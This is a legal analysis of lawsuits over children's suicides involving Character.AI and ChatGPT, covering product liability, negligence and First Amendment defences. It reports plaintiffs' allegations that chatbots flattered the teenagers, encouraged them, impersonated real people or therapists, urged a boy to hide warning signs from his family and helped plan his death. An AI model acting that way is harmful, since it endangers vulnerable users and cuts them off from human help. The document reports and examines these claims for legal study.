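# Product liability and free speech in lawsuits over children's deaths and AI chatbots

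## The lawsuits and the law a reader needs

Since October 2024, parents have sued the makers of AI chatbots in American courts over their children's suicides. These chatbots are programs that simulate conversation using large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to produce likely continuations of it. The defendants are Character Technologies, which makes the role-play app Character.AI; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which supplied computing services to Character Technologies and later licensed its model. The parents claim that the chatbots are defective products and that the companies carelessly sold them without warning of the danger.

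The parents treat a chatbot's reply to a child as the behaviour of a machine whose makers decided how it would behave, while the companies treat it as speech. Character Technologies and its co-defendants argued in a motion quoted by Futurism that "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide," has constitutional protection. Judge Anne Conway, who heard that motion, took the product claim to concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a phrase that appears in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Much of the litigation is over whether anyone can separate the app's defects from its ideas and expressions when its whole function is to produce sentences.

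### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Megan Garcia, a lawyer and the mother of Sewell Setzer III, brought the first of these suits in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) (the Garcia order), is the easiest place to follow her allegations because it recounts them at length before its legal analysis.

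Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. The app was then rated suitable for ages twelve and up. He messaged several of its personas, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those exchanges were romantic and sexual. In one, the persona of Daenerys Targaryen asked him to stay faithful and take no interest in other women. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, spent more time alone in his room, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the persona. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, attributed his problems to social media.

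On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys persona that he could come home to her right now. The reply asked him to do so. He died about an hour later. (The order misprints the year of this exchange as 2025.)

Those last lines don't mention death, and a stranger could take them for a reunion in a love story. In an earlier exchange, Sewell had used similar words about staying alive, writing that he would keep living and keep trying to get back to her. So Garcia's case depends heavily on the ten months that came before. In her Senate statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) said that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who was. She said the platform had no way to alert an adult. She also said she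 had not been allowed to read his final messages, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died on 11 April that year, aged 16. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company.

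The fullest account of their allegations is the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, drafted by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork, including geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs. He also asked it about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he started writing about loneliness and feeling nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. The replies were sympathetic and invited him to say more. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from the people around him. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see.

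The Raines allege much more than emotional attachment. They say that ChatGPT began giving Adam practical information about suicide in January 2025, and that in April it helped him plan his death and offered to draft a note. They also say that when he wrote about leaving a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

Edelson PC links these replies to decisions at OpenAI. The firm says that in 2022 ChatGPT was instructed to refuse outright when a user raised self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with instructions to let users feel heard, never to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025 it removed suicide from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. In the complaint, Edelson PC also blames features of GPT-4o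 itself, including a memory that stored personal details across conversations, humanlike mannerisms, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

The family's lawyers allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that the rise came after the February change. That timing fits their theory, but it would also fit if Adam's condition was getting worse for other reasons. Bloomberg Government reported that they also allege OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The flagged messages bear directly on what the company could have known. The count of ChatGPT's mentions is harder to use because it would include replies that gave the number of a crisis line.

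OpenAI first responded by offering sympathy and saying it was reviewing the filing. The same day, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked harmful content and linked users to emergency services.

### Personas and general assistants

The two products work in similar ways underneath, but users interact with them differently. On Character.AI, a user picks a "Character", which may be a fictional person, a celebrity or an interviewer, or creates one by typing in a name, a description and a definition. Users can also adopt personas, as Sewell did, and these affect how the Characters respond. According to the allegations in the Garcia order, the designers made the exchange resemble messaging another person: an ellipsis appears while a Character is "typing", the replies contain stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", and many Characters, when asked, insist that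 they are real people.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech organisation, compares the Florida suit to earlier ones against other forms of media. The comparison is more natural for a chatbot playing a queen from a television series than for ChatGPT, which is presented as one assistant for every purpose and which Adam consulted about chemistry homework and then about his own mind. The user of a role-play app has at least chosen a fiction, whereas Adam had no comparable signal that the sympathy in the replies was a performance.

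Custom Characters raise a further difficulty because users supply part of the material. Garcia argues that this matters little because even a custom Character relies mainly on Character Technologies' programming and training data. This allegation supports her case for holding the company responsible.

### Other suits over minors' deaths

Later suits include these three:

| Case | Child and age | Product | Court | Filed |
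|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montoya v. Character Technologies* | Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | US District Court, Colorado | 15 September 2025 |
| *Lacey v. OpenAI* | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT | San Francisco Superior Court | 6 November 2025 |
| *Habib v. OpenAI* | Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | San Francisco Superior Court | 14 October 2026 |

Juliana Peralta died in November 2023, before Sewell, but her parents sued almost a year after Garcia did. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) described her as an honour-roll student who felt isolated when she began confiding in a persona called Hero. Her family's lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), say she told Character.AI several times that she planned to take her life and that the company neither intervened nor offered her help. The lawyers announced two more suits with hers, both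 on behalf of children who are alive.

Amaurie Lacey's case was one of seven that lawyers filed against OpenAI on a single day. Ortutay (2025) reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* that the other six concern adults. Lacey's family alleges that he turned to ChatGPT for help, and that the chatbot caused addiction and depression and eventually advised him on how to die.

The Habib case is unusual because the family blames philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led Mathias into these conversations unprompted and persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. They say Mathias, who came from Rabieh in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32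 times in three sessions. If these conversations are central to the case, it will be harder to separate from a complaint about ideas than Raine. A 15-year-old can find a pessimistic view of existence in a library, so the family will need to show what was different about getting it from a product that answered him personally and kept the conversation going.

The lawyers expect the Habib case to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431, the coordinated proceeding for California suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. State attorneys general filed eight of them, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A North Carolina couple have also sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening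 obsession" (quoted in Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

### Tort, negligence and strict liability

The parents' main claims are torts, which are civil wrongs, other than broken contracts, for which a court can order compensation. The injured person brings a tort case, whereas the state prosecutes a crime. That person usually has to show only that the facts they allege are more likely true than not. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, even in federal court, so the same question about a chatbot may have different answers in Florida, Colorado and California.

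Negligence is the most general of these torts. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and that this failure caused a harm the law compensates. The judge or jury examines the defendant's conduct, which in Raine would include whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o carefully enough before the launch.

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable even if it took great care. The best-known American statement of the rule is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1963. A piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool and struck William Greenman on the forehead. The court held that a manufacturer is liable when a defect in a product it puts on the market injures someone. It reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people who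 get hurt are powerless to protect themselves. In practice, the plaintiff doesn't have to reconstruct who at the company knew what, which is usually the expensive part of a lawsuit.

Two of the Raines' seven claims are for strict liability, one for a design defect (a flaw in the plan of the product, present in every copy) and one for failure to warn. Two more make the same allegations under negligence, in case a court decides that ChatGPT is a service. Strict liability applies only to products, so those claims would then fail, but the negligence claims may survive.

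Wrongful death is a claim by surviving relatives for their own losses. The old common law gave them nothing, so killing someone could cost a defendant less than injuring them, and legislatures had to create the claim by statute. The claim requires an underlying wrong, so if the Raines cannot prove a defect, negligence or another wrongful act, it fails. They have also brought a survival action, which is the claim Adam could have made had he lived. Garcia likewise sues both for herself and as representative of her son's estate.

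### Why a damages award counts as government action

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to the states. It does not bind private parties, so it may seem not to apply to a lawsuit between a mother and a software company, where no legislature has banned anything and no official has censored anyone.

The Supreme Court addressed that objection in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. Alabama's courts had reasoned that the Constitution restrains states and does not apply to private disputes. The justices held that although Sullivan was formally a private plaintiff, Alabama had still exercised state power, because its courts had applied a rule of Alabama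 law to make the newspaper pay. They added that the award was a thousand times the largest fine available under the state's criminal libel statute, so a publisher had more to fear from a civil suit than from a prosecution.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a Florida jury orders Character Technologies to pay because of what a persona wrote to Sewell, Florida has penalised those words. The company can therefore raise a First Amendment defence, but that doesn't mean the defence will succeed. Courts regularly award damages for fraud and defamation, and *Sullivan* itself allowed public officials to win if they could prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Character Technologies would still have to show that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, and that the amendment protects this kind of speech from the parents'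 claims.

The First Amendment was an obvious defence for the defendants in Garcia to lead with, alongside the argument that the app is not a product, because it would defeat every claim if it succeeded in full. It is also federal law, so defendants could raise it in any state. A ruling that Character.AI is a service would defeat only the product claims and leave the negligence claims in place. Megan Garcia finds the First Amendment argument offensive. She told the senators that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison.

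### What a judge assumes on a motion to dismiss

Courts have made most of their decisions about chatbots and children's deaths on motions to dismiss. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant asks the court to end the case early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. The California equivalent is the demurrer.

The Garcia order sets out the federal test for judging a complaint. The judge accepts the factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and the complaint must contain enough facts to make the defendant's liability plausible. The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions, even when a lawyer has labelled them as facts. Judge Conway therefore had to assume that many Characters insist they are real people, which is an allegation about what the app does, but not that the app is defective, which is a legal conclusion the facts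 have to support.

The section of her order headed "The Tragic Story of Sewell Setzer III" summarizes one side's pleading, though it reads like a finding and is easy to quote as one. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, makes the same point about the whole ruling, since deciding that a claim is sufficiently pleaded does not establish that the facts are true or that the claim will succeed later.

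A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can gather evidence. The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and the defendant can ask for judgment again based on that evidence. A jury hears the case only after this stage, if the parties have not settled. FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court who loses a motion to dismiss has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle a group of suits that, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), included cases over the suicides of two teenagers.

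## Whether a chatbot is a product

The parents want courts to call a chatbot a product because that would change what a jury has to decide. *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985), a California appeal over a plane crash, shows the difference. The jury had found that the maker of a navigational chart was not negligent and had put all the blame on the flight crew. The appeals court sent the case back anyway, because the trial judge had not let the jury consider strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. OpenAI could likewise convince a jury that it tested GPT-4o with proper care and still owe the Raines damages if ChatGPT is a product with a defect that caused the harm.

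A ruling that chatbots are not products wouldn't end the suits. In October 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims over their design continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a jury in one of those cases found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026.

### The definition and the mushroom guide

American courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement has no force until a state's courts adopt it. The Institute defines a product in section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Land and electricity can also count if people distribute and use them in much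 the same way as tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a business sells them. Bexis (2023), a defence-side blogger who surveyed the law state by state, quotes a comment to the section in which the Institute approves of courts that refused strict liability because the plaintiff was complaining about information and not the object that carried it.

The best-known case on information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), which a federal appeals court decided under California law. The two plaintiffs had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

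Sneed distinguished the paper and print of a book, such as a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. A reader poisoned by the ink might therefore have a product claim, but a reader misled about a deadly species would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or misrepresentation. Sneed noted that every example of a product in the older Restatement (Second) was a physical thing, such as a tire or an insecticide. He also worried that liability without fault would deter authors, and quoted a New York court that had asked whether anyone would then risk writing about how to cut trees or keep bees. Strict liability may also discourage some innovation in goods, but he thought society could bear that loss more easily than the loss of new ideas.

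The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule that would have covered only instructions for dangerous physical activities. Sneed rejected it because he saw no reliable way to hold publishers strictly liable for books on how to exercise properly while exempting books on how to live a good life. ChatGPT gives both kinds of advice, sometimes in the same conversation. In the Habib case, the family blames conversations about suffering and the flourishing life, which closely resemble Sneed's example of books on how to live a good life.

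He also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. This part of the ruling is less useful to the AI companies, because Putnam published someone else's text, whereas OpenAI and Character Technologies built the systems that compose the replies.

### Charts that counted as products

Jeppesen & Company published charts that guide pilots towards an airport. On a snowy night in December 1972, a jet preparing to land at Adirondack Airport in New York hit Johnson Hill, killing everyone on board. At 2,257 feet, the hill was the highest point in the area, but Jeppesen's chart omitted it and showed a nearby hill of 1,991 feet. The plane was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart.

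The trial judge had thought strict liability covered only physically dangerous things, such as explosives, and the paper itself was harmless. Gates called this an error. He reasoned that a court should ask whether the policies behind strict liability apply to an item, instead of consulting the dictionary definition of "product". He relied partly on *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*, a 1983 case about a pilot who diverted to an airport in West Virginia with Jeppesen's area chart but no detailed approach chart. Jeppesen had argued that its charts were merely a service. The federal judges replied that Jeppesen mass-produced and marketed the charts, and should therefore bear the cost of accidents caused by their defects. They distinguished the charts from data that a supplier prepares for one customer under an individual arrangement.

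A mushroom guide, like a chart, is mass-produced information on paper, so Sneed had to explain how the two differed. He compared a chart to a compass, a technical instrument that the user follows directly, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. He added that "Computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another item like the chart.

The case did not involve software, so he decided nothing about it. His remark also fits a navigation program that gives the wrong bearing better than it fits a chatbot, because it is harder to say what result GPT-4o was designed to yield. If it was designed to produce long, agreeable conversations, then by the Raines' own account it did so. But they also allege that OpenAI instructed the model not to encourage self-harm, and by that standard the replies they complain of would be failures. In the Adirondack case,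 Gates gave weight to the similar fact that Jeppesen's staff had left out one of the highest points, which the company's production manual required them to chart.

### The companies' argument

Character Technologies argues that product liability does not cover services or intangible content and ideas, according to a summary of its position in George Mason University's slides on chatbot liability (2026). The argument is based on the premises that software is intangible, that the companies supply it as a service, and that what the user receives is words.

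According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued in its motion to dismiss that its chatbot is software and not a tangible good. Plenty of legal authority supports this argument. The California judge in the 2023 social media cases said of the platforms' algorithms that "one cannot reach out and touch them". But electricity is also intangible, and the Institute's section 19 allows it to count as a product. A few courts have also treated software as physical. Bexis found a Louisiana tax case in which the state's supreme court held that recorded software is part of the physical world, and a federal judge later relied on that case to let a strict liability claim over software proceed.

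OpenAI relies more on the argument that its chatbot is a service. National Law Review reported that OpenAI's filings in the coordinated California cases describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the choice between product and service as an unresolved threshold question.

The case law on apps helps OpenAI somewhat. In *Doe v. Uber*, a California trial judge asked what the customer was mainly trying to get and concluded that it was a ride, so the app was a means to a service. Other judges have reasoned similarly that Airbnb and Facebook are closer to services because they connect users with one another. It is less clear how this test would apply to ChatGPT. Adam Raine was using the program itself, not reaching a driver, a landlord or a friend through it. But one could also say that he wanted a service, first a tutor's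 and later a counsellor's.

Calling a chatbot a service can also help a plaintiff. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that the insurer treats OpenAI as a service provider subject to professional liability. A company that argues its chatbot is a service may have to say what kind of service it is and what standard of care applies when a user confides suicidal thoughts.

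The premise that words are not products is the most serious obstacle for the parents, because it would still apply even if a court treated the software as a product. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and argued that the game's interactivity made it more than a film. The judge held that the images and ideas in the game were no more a product than those on a cinema screen. In a 2022 suit over a Netflix series, a federal judge in California wrote, "Without the content, there would be no claim." The companies can make the same argument about the messages to Sewell and Adam.

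### The parents' reply

The parents answer that each company makes one system and distributes it to everybody. They are relying on the original reason for strict liability, which Lawfare traces to the rise of mass production. Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, argued in the 1940s that mass production had ended the close relationship between maker and buyer, and that ordinary people could no longer understand manufacturing processes, which were often valuable secrets. Megan Garcia is in roughly that position, because she says Character Technologies withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets.

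The parents also argue that a chatbot's design is uniform. Every reply is new, and a company could argue that this makes a chatbot more like the individually prepared data in *Saloomey* than like a printed chart. The parents focus on the model and its instructions, which the company creates once for a very large number of users. If OpenAI rewrote its rules on self-harm in May 2024, as the Raines allege, it changed how ChatGPT would treat all those users, much as a carmaker changes the brakes on a whole model line. Personal memory and user-written Characters complicate the comparison, but the companies designed those features too.

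The maker's control also separates a chatbot from Facebook or Airbnb, where other people write the posts and rent out the rooms. OpenAI trains the model, decides when to release it and can withdraw it. A 16-year-old user has no way to inspect any of this.

These facts are a good answer to the claim that a chatbot is a service, but a weaker one to the claim that it consists of words. Putnam's encyclopedia was mass-produced in identical copies, and Sneed still refused to call its contents a product. The parents therefore have to find a defect in something other than the ideas in the chatbot's replies.

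### Judge Conway's ruling

In the Garcia order, Judge Conway let the product liability claims proceed. Florida's supreme court has adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second), which gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Conway observed that in new situations the state's justices consider the purpose of strict liability and decisions elsewhere. They had used this approach to extend strict liability to protect injured bystanders in 1976 and to cover companies that lease out goods in 1994.

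She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or expressions as products, but found them split over virtual platforms. The California ruling found Facebook to be more like a service. In a 2023 federal ruling on social media addiction, the judge declined to label whole platforms and instead compared each disputed function with a physical object, likening parental controls to the locks on bottles and televisions, and limits on screen time to timers. Bexis complains that this judge "simply made something up", since no state had adopted such a test.

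Conway's closest Florida authority was *Brookes v. Lyft*, a trial court decision from 2022. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that a defect in the app had distracted the driver. The judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from the defect, not from ideas or expressions in the app. Conway also cited *T.V. v. Grindr*, in which a federal magistrate judge stressed that Grindr designed its dating app, marketed it around the world and made money from it.

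Conway then separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from those about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent material and made its Characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas within it.

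The Florida authority behind this is thin. *Brookes* is an unpublished decision by one trial judge, and Bexis points out that it cites no Florida precedent on the question. As Conway acknowledged in a footnote, no district judge adopted the recommendation in *Grindr*, because the parties ended the case after Grindr objected. *Brookes* was also an easier case, because an app can distract a driver whatever words are on the screen, while the alleged harm to Sewell depended on what the chatbot said. Since the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, an appeal court is unlikely to test Conway's reasoning in this case.

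Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thinks Conway should have gone further than the general rule that ideas and words are not products. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability applies only to chattels, meaning movable physical things, so intangibles such as internet content and services are never products. He also calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

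A categorical rule would tell companies in advance whether product liability applied to them, but it is hard to reconcile with section 19's treatment of electricity and would make liability depend on the medium. Jeppesen would be strictly liable for leaving Johnson Hill off a paper chart, but not for leaving it off the same chart on a cockpit screen. Goldman's point about defects and ideas is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on tangibility. It also applies more strongly to a chatbot than to Lyft's app, since a chatbot's function is to produce sentences.

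Other states' courts are free to disagree with Conway. In Colorado, where Juliana Peralta's parents sued, the precedents conflict. The *Saloomey* judges were applying Colorado law when they called a chart a product, but in 2002 a federal judge predicted that the state's courts would not treat the ideas in a video game as one. The question is more pressing in California, where the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and a California appeal court wrote in 1989 that a product is "a physical article". But the parents can cite the Adirondack decision, which also comes from a California appeal court and therefore carries more weight there than the trial rulings on Uber and Facebook. In 2014 another appeal court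 let a claim over allegedly defective software continue, but only because the defendant had not argued, as OpenAI now does, that software could not be a product.

### Attempts to settle the label by statute

Congress could decide whether a chatbot is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for harms from causes such as defective design or missing warnings. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. If it became law, OpenAI could no longer defeat such a claim by calling ChatGPT a service. The company could still argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, because Congress cannot remove a constitutional defence by statute.

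The European Union has already decided that software is a product, in a new Product Liability Directive that covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, this applies whether a company installs the software on a device, runs it in the cloud or supplies it as a service. But under a rule much like the one in the mushroom case, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book or a media file. European courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is part of the software or information that the software delivers.

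## Strict liability for defective design and missing warnings

Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the parents still have to show that it is defective. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the company was careless, but the company doesn't have to pay for every injury its product causes. A kitchen knife, for example, can cut its owner without being defective. The parents say the companies designed their chatbots dangerously and didn't adequately warn of the danger. Because a design defect is present in every copy, the Raines have to point to something about GPT-4o itself, not to a malfunction limited to their son's account.

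### Two tests for a dangerous design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts usually call risk-benefit, the jury compares the design's danger with its benefits.

A product can pass one test and fail the other. Most smokers know that cigarettes are dangerous, so a cigarette may be as safe as its buyer expects even if a jury would find that its dangers outweigh its benefits. Tobacco companies have therefore sometimes asked courts to use the consumer expectations test, as Pariente (2015) pointed out in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*. Her opinion for the Florida Supreme Court is the main authority on which test applies to Megan Garcia's claims.

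### Florida after *Aubin*

William Aubin supervised building work in Sarasota from 1972 to 1974 and breathed in dust from wall and ceiling products that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. Doctors diagnosed him with a fatal cancer in 2008. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out his judgment of about $6.6 million. The court followed the Restatement (Third), which uses the risk-utility test and generally requires the plaintiff to prove that the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. Aubin's lawyers had offered no evidence of an alternative design because they thought Florida law didn't require it.

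Pariente agreed with them and reinstated the judgment. She objected that the newer rule would bring negligence back into strict liability and then require more proof than an ordinary negligence claim does. She also reasoned that manufacturers shape what buyers expect by how they present their products, so it is fair to judge the products by those expectations. This reasoning helps Garcia because Character.AI was rated for ages twelve and up while Sewell was using it, and a parent who saw that rating would hardly have expected sexual role-play with a 14-year-old.

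Florida still uses the risk-utility test. The state's standard jury instructions give it and the consumer-expectations test as alternative definitions of a design defect, and Pariente did not change them. A plaintiff may offer evidence of a safer design, and the defendant may respond that none existed or that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

A later decision, *Cavanaugh v. Stryker*, limits *Aubin*. The case concerned a device that surgeons use to clear away blood, and a patient who had died during lung surgery. Faegre Drinker's *Florida Appellate Court Authorizes the Use of the Risk-Utility Test* (2020) explains that the court approved a jury instruction on risk-utility alone because ordinary consumers encounter such a device only through a medical professional. Character Technologies could argue that an LLM is at least as complicated. But Sewell downloaded the app himself,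 and the court read *Aubin* as allowing the consumer expectations test wherever an ordinary consumer could form expectations about the product.

### California after *Barker* and *Soule*

The California Supreme Court adopted both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, and a plaintiff in California can win under either. Under the risk-benefit test, the court told juries to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users.

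The court also required the defendant to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. This rule appears in *Demara v. Raymond Corp*, a 2017 appeal decision quoted by the legal research company Alexi. In Florida, the plaintiff has to prove the defect. If the evidence about a safeguard is evenly balanced, OpenAI would therefore lose on this point in California, while Character Technologies would win on it in Florida.

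The California court narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule's ankles broke in a collision when a front wheel of her Camaro came loose and pushed the floor into her feet. Baxter, writing for the majority, held that the trial judge should not have let the jury decide the case on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel assembly should behave in a crash at that angle. The test is for cases where everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below the minimum safety anyone would assume, such as a car that explodes while idling at a traffic light. Soule kept her award because the mistake had not affected the result.

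The consumer expectations test can apply even to complicated machinery. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), a driver complained that her airbag had not inflated in a collision, and the appeal court held that the trial judge was wrong to reject the test as a matter of law. But relying on the test alone is risky for a plaintiff. One mother did so after her two-year-old climbed into her Tesla, started it and ran into her. In 2026 a California appeal court upheld the decision to end her case, because she had not shown that drivers share a minimum expectation for that situation.

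The Raines plead both tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then give him instructions and encouragement for suicide. A juror can judge that without knowing how an LLM works. The test suits other parts of their case less well, because people have little common experience of how warm a chatbot should sound, how much it should remember, or when it should stop talking to someone in distress. A judge could reasonably leave those questions to the risk-benefit test.

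### The defects alleged in Character.AI

In the Garcia order, Judge Conway let Garcia's complaints about age checks, reporting, indecent content and humanlike Characters proceed without applying either test to them, so any comparison with what happened to Sewell has to be tentative.

The missing age check alone adds little to Garcia's case, because Sewell was 14 and the app was rated for users as young as 12, so even a perfect check would have let him in. A check would have helped only if Character Technologies had also set a higher minimum age or given minors a different version. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman argues that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. He added "until we hear otherwise", and a month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court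 upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The decision means the First Amendment does not bar every online age-check requirement, but it doesn't settle what a state may require of a role-play app.

The reporting allegation also depends on which kind of mechanism Garcia means. A button for reporting a bad reply would probably have done little for a boy who believed he was in love with the persona. A system that alerted a parent or a trained staff member might have done more, since it would not have relied on Sewell to complain.

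The humanlike personas are the most distinctive part of Garcia's case. Before the founders of Character Technologies left Google, employees at Google had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to text from a language model, because people tend to assume that words come from a person. Garcia alleges that this happened to Sewell. He wrote in his journal that he and the Daenerys persona both became depressed when they were apart. According to her complaint, he lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not real. She also alleges that some Characters presented themselves as psychologists and therapists with expertise in specific treatments.

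Character Technologies can argue that users come for personas that talk like people. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would have to count that as a real benefit. But Garcia doesn't need to show that the company should have abolished personas. The chatbot could have stayed in character as Daenerys for most conversations and broken character when a user mentioned suicide. That change would have affected other users very little.

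In her Senate statement, Garcia also objected to chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Raines allege something similar about ChatGPT.

### The defects alleged in ChatGPT

Since the first version of their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the Raines have blamed GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. In the opening summary of the amended complaint, Edelson PC added an allegation about OpenAI's changes to its rules on self-harm.

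OpenAI switched the memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on. His parents say that GPT-4o stored his values, tastes and beliefs, and used them to write replies that would appeal to him. It also recorded that he was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". It is hard to call memory a defect on its own, because those facts could also have helped the system detect that a child was in danger. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI used the stored details to personalise the conversation but not to protect him.

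To support their claim that GPT-4o was too agreeable, the family quote OpenAI's admission that it "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". They also say it kept Adam engaged when he mentioned suicide, by expressing concern and then inviting him to keep talking. They allege that by March 2025 he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning, and that they eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

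They also allege that OpenAI's software noticed the danger and did nothing about it. OpenAI has a moderation tool that scores messages and images for categories such as self-harm. The amended complaint gives these counts for Adam's conversations:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
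| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |

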